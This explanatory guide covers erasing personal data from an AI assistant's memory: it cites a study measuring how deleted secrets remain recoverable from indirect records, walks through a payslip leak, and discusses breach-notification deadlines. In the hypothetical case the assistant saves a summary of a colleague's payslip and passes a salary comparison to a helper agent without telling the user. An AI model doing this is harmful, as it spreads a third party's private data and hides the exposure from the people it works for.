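Deleted information can also be worked out from other records that don't state it. Suppose the payslip shows that a colleague earns €4,200 a month. The employer deletes the payslip and its summary, but the assistant has also noted that Ana earns €400 less than this colleague, and another note gives Ana's salary as €3,800. Anyone with both notes can work out the colleague's salary. Someone could also calculate it from a note that the colleague pays €210 a month into the pension scheme and another that the contribution rate is 5%.

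Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, define successful forgetting in a way that covers such cases. Let *D* be the messages that state the secret, and let 𝒮 be the collection of smallest sets of other messages that together imply it. A deletion *X* succeeds if

*D* ⊆ *X* and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S* ∈ 𝒮

That is, it has to remove every direct statement and at least one message from each set. Here the employer can delete the notes about the €400 difference and the €210 contribution. It can keep Ana's own salary and the pension rate, which the assistant may need.

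Zhang and colleagues wrote 456 secrets into 15 long invented conversations, each averaging 2,893 messages. They then measured recovery in two ways, with the same model answering a multiple-choice question each time. Native recovery is the share of secrets the model finds through the assistant's normal search. Residual recovery is the share it works out when the researchers hand it all the surviving records that bear on the secret. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash with a memory that stores each message separately:

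| Deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Only the messages stating the secret | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| Those and the ten top search results | 19.1% | 58.6% |
| Those and ten messages the model chose from twenty search results | 7.5% | 41.4% |

After the most careful deletion, the assistant's normal search would have missed about 82% of the secrets that were still recoverable [(41.4 − 7.5) ÷ 41.4]. Across five memory designs and four models, 39% to 76% of secrets could still be recovered after this deletion. An operator who only asks the assistant whether it remembers the payslip could easily conclude that the deletion worked.

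The main problem was the search, whose twenty results contained only about half of the indirect evidence because other messages looked more like the deletion request. In a subset of 144 secrets, deleting all twenty results rather than the chosen ten reduced residual recovery by at most 6.5 points, while choosing ten from sixty results reduced it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. An operator should therefore search more widely before deleting more. Zhang and colleagues also suggest following names from one record to the next, which might find a message about a company's owner that shares no other words with the request.

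Residual recovery is a severe test, since a snooping colleague would not be handed exactly the relevant records out of thousands. The researchers designed each secret to be deducible, so the results don't show how often this happens in a real mailbox. They did not measure how much less useful the assistant became. Deleting the direct copies and the obvious comparisons may be enough for a salary, but the wider search is worth the trouble for a diagnosis or a witness's address.

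### Ana's payslip

Suppose Ana is preparing for her pay review at 10 a.m. on a Monday when the assistant mentions that a colleague earns €4,200. It should have stopped and told her when it first opened the colleague's payslip, but it saved a summary instead. Ana tells her employer, which revokes the assistant's access and secures its logs. The logs show when the assistant opened the payslip, which notes it saved, and that it passed a salary comparison to a helper agent.

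| Copy | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll's email to Ana | Message identifier in the log | Delete it from her mailbox; payroll keeps its own original |
| Summary in the assistant's memory | Record of its source, or a search for the figures | Delete it and its embedding |
| Notes on the €400 difference and the pension contribution | Records of what drew on the summary, and a wide search | Delete them |
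| The helper agent's memory | Log of messages between agents | Delete the comparison and anything based on it |
| The provider's logs | Contract and enquiry to the provider | Have the provider delete them and confirm in writing |
| Backups | List of backup dates | Apply the deletion again if anyone restores one |

Payroll's original email was probably a breach whatever the assistant did, because it disclosed the payslip to the wrong person. apd.cat's *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* (2026) reports a similar mistake by the Spanish regulator, which sent documents with names, identity numbers and signatures to the wrong recipient. The recipient alerted the regulator the same day. The regulator rated the risk as not high and took more than five months to make the official notification.

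If the employer first learned of the payslip on Monday, it has until Thursday at 10 a.m. to notify the regulator. If payroll noticed its mistake months ago, the deadline has probably passed, and the employer should notify now and explain the delay. It may not have to notify if only Ana saw the figure, the provider was bound by contract and the payslip contained nothing that would help a fraudster. Not notifying would be much harder to justify if the payslip showed a bank account number or a deduction that reveals a debt, or if Ana used an assistant through her own consumer account.

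If the employer is unsure by Wednesday, it should send a first notification and add details later. It should also tell the colleague, even if the risk is below Article 34's threshold. The employer made the mistake, and the colleague may know of a danger the employer has overlooked, such as a former partner who works in Ana's department.

Before restoring access, the employer can place a synthetic payslip in a test copy of the system, let the assistant summarise it, and run the same deletion. The assistant should then answer questions about the salary in the same way as one that never received the payslip. The comparison is needed because an assistant might guess the salary correctly from a published pay scale. The reviewer can search for the figure like any other planted marker, but should also read the raw replies, because Saleh and colleagues found that automatic scoring can record a failure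 when a model reveals the secret in the wrong format. Finally, the reviewer should restore an old backup of the test system and ask the questions again.
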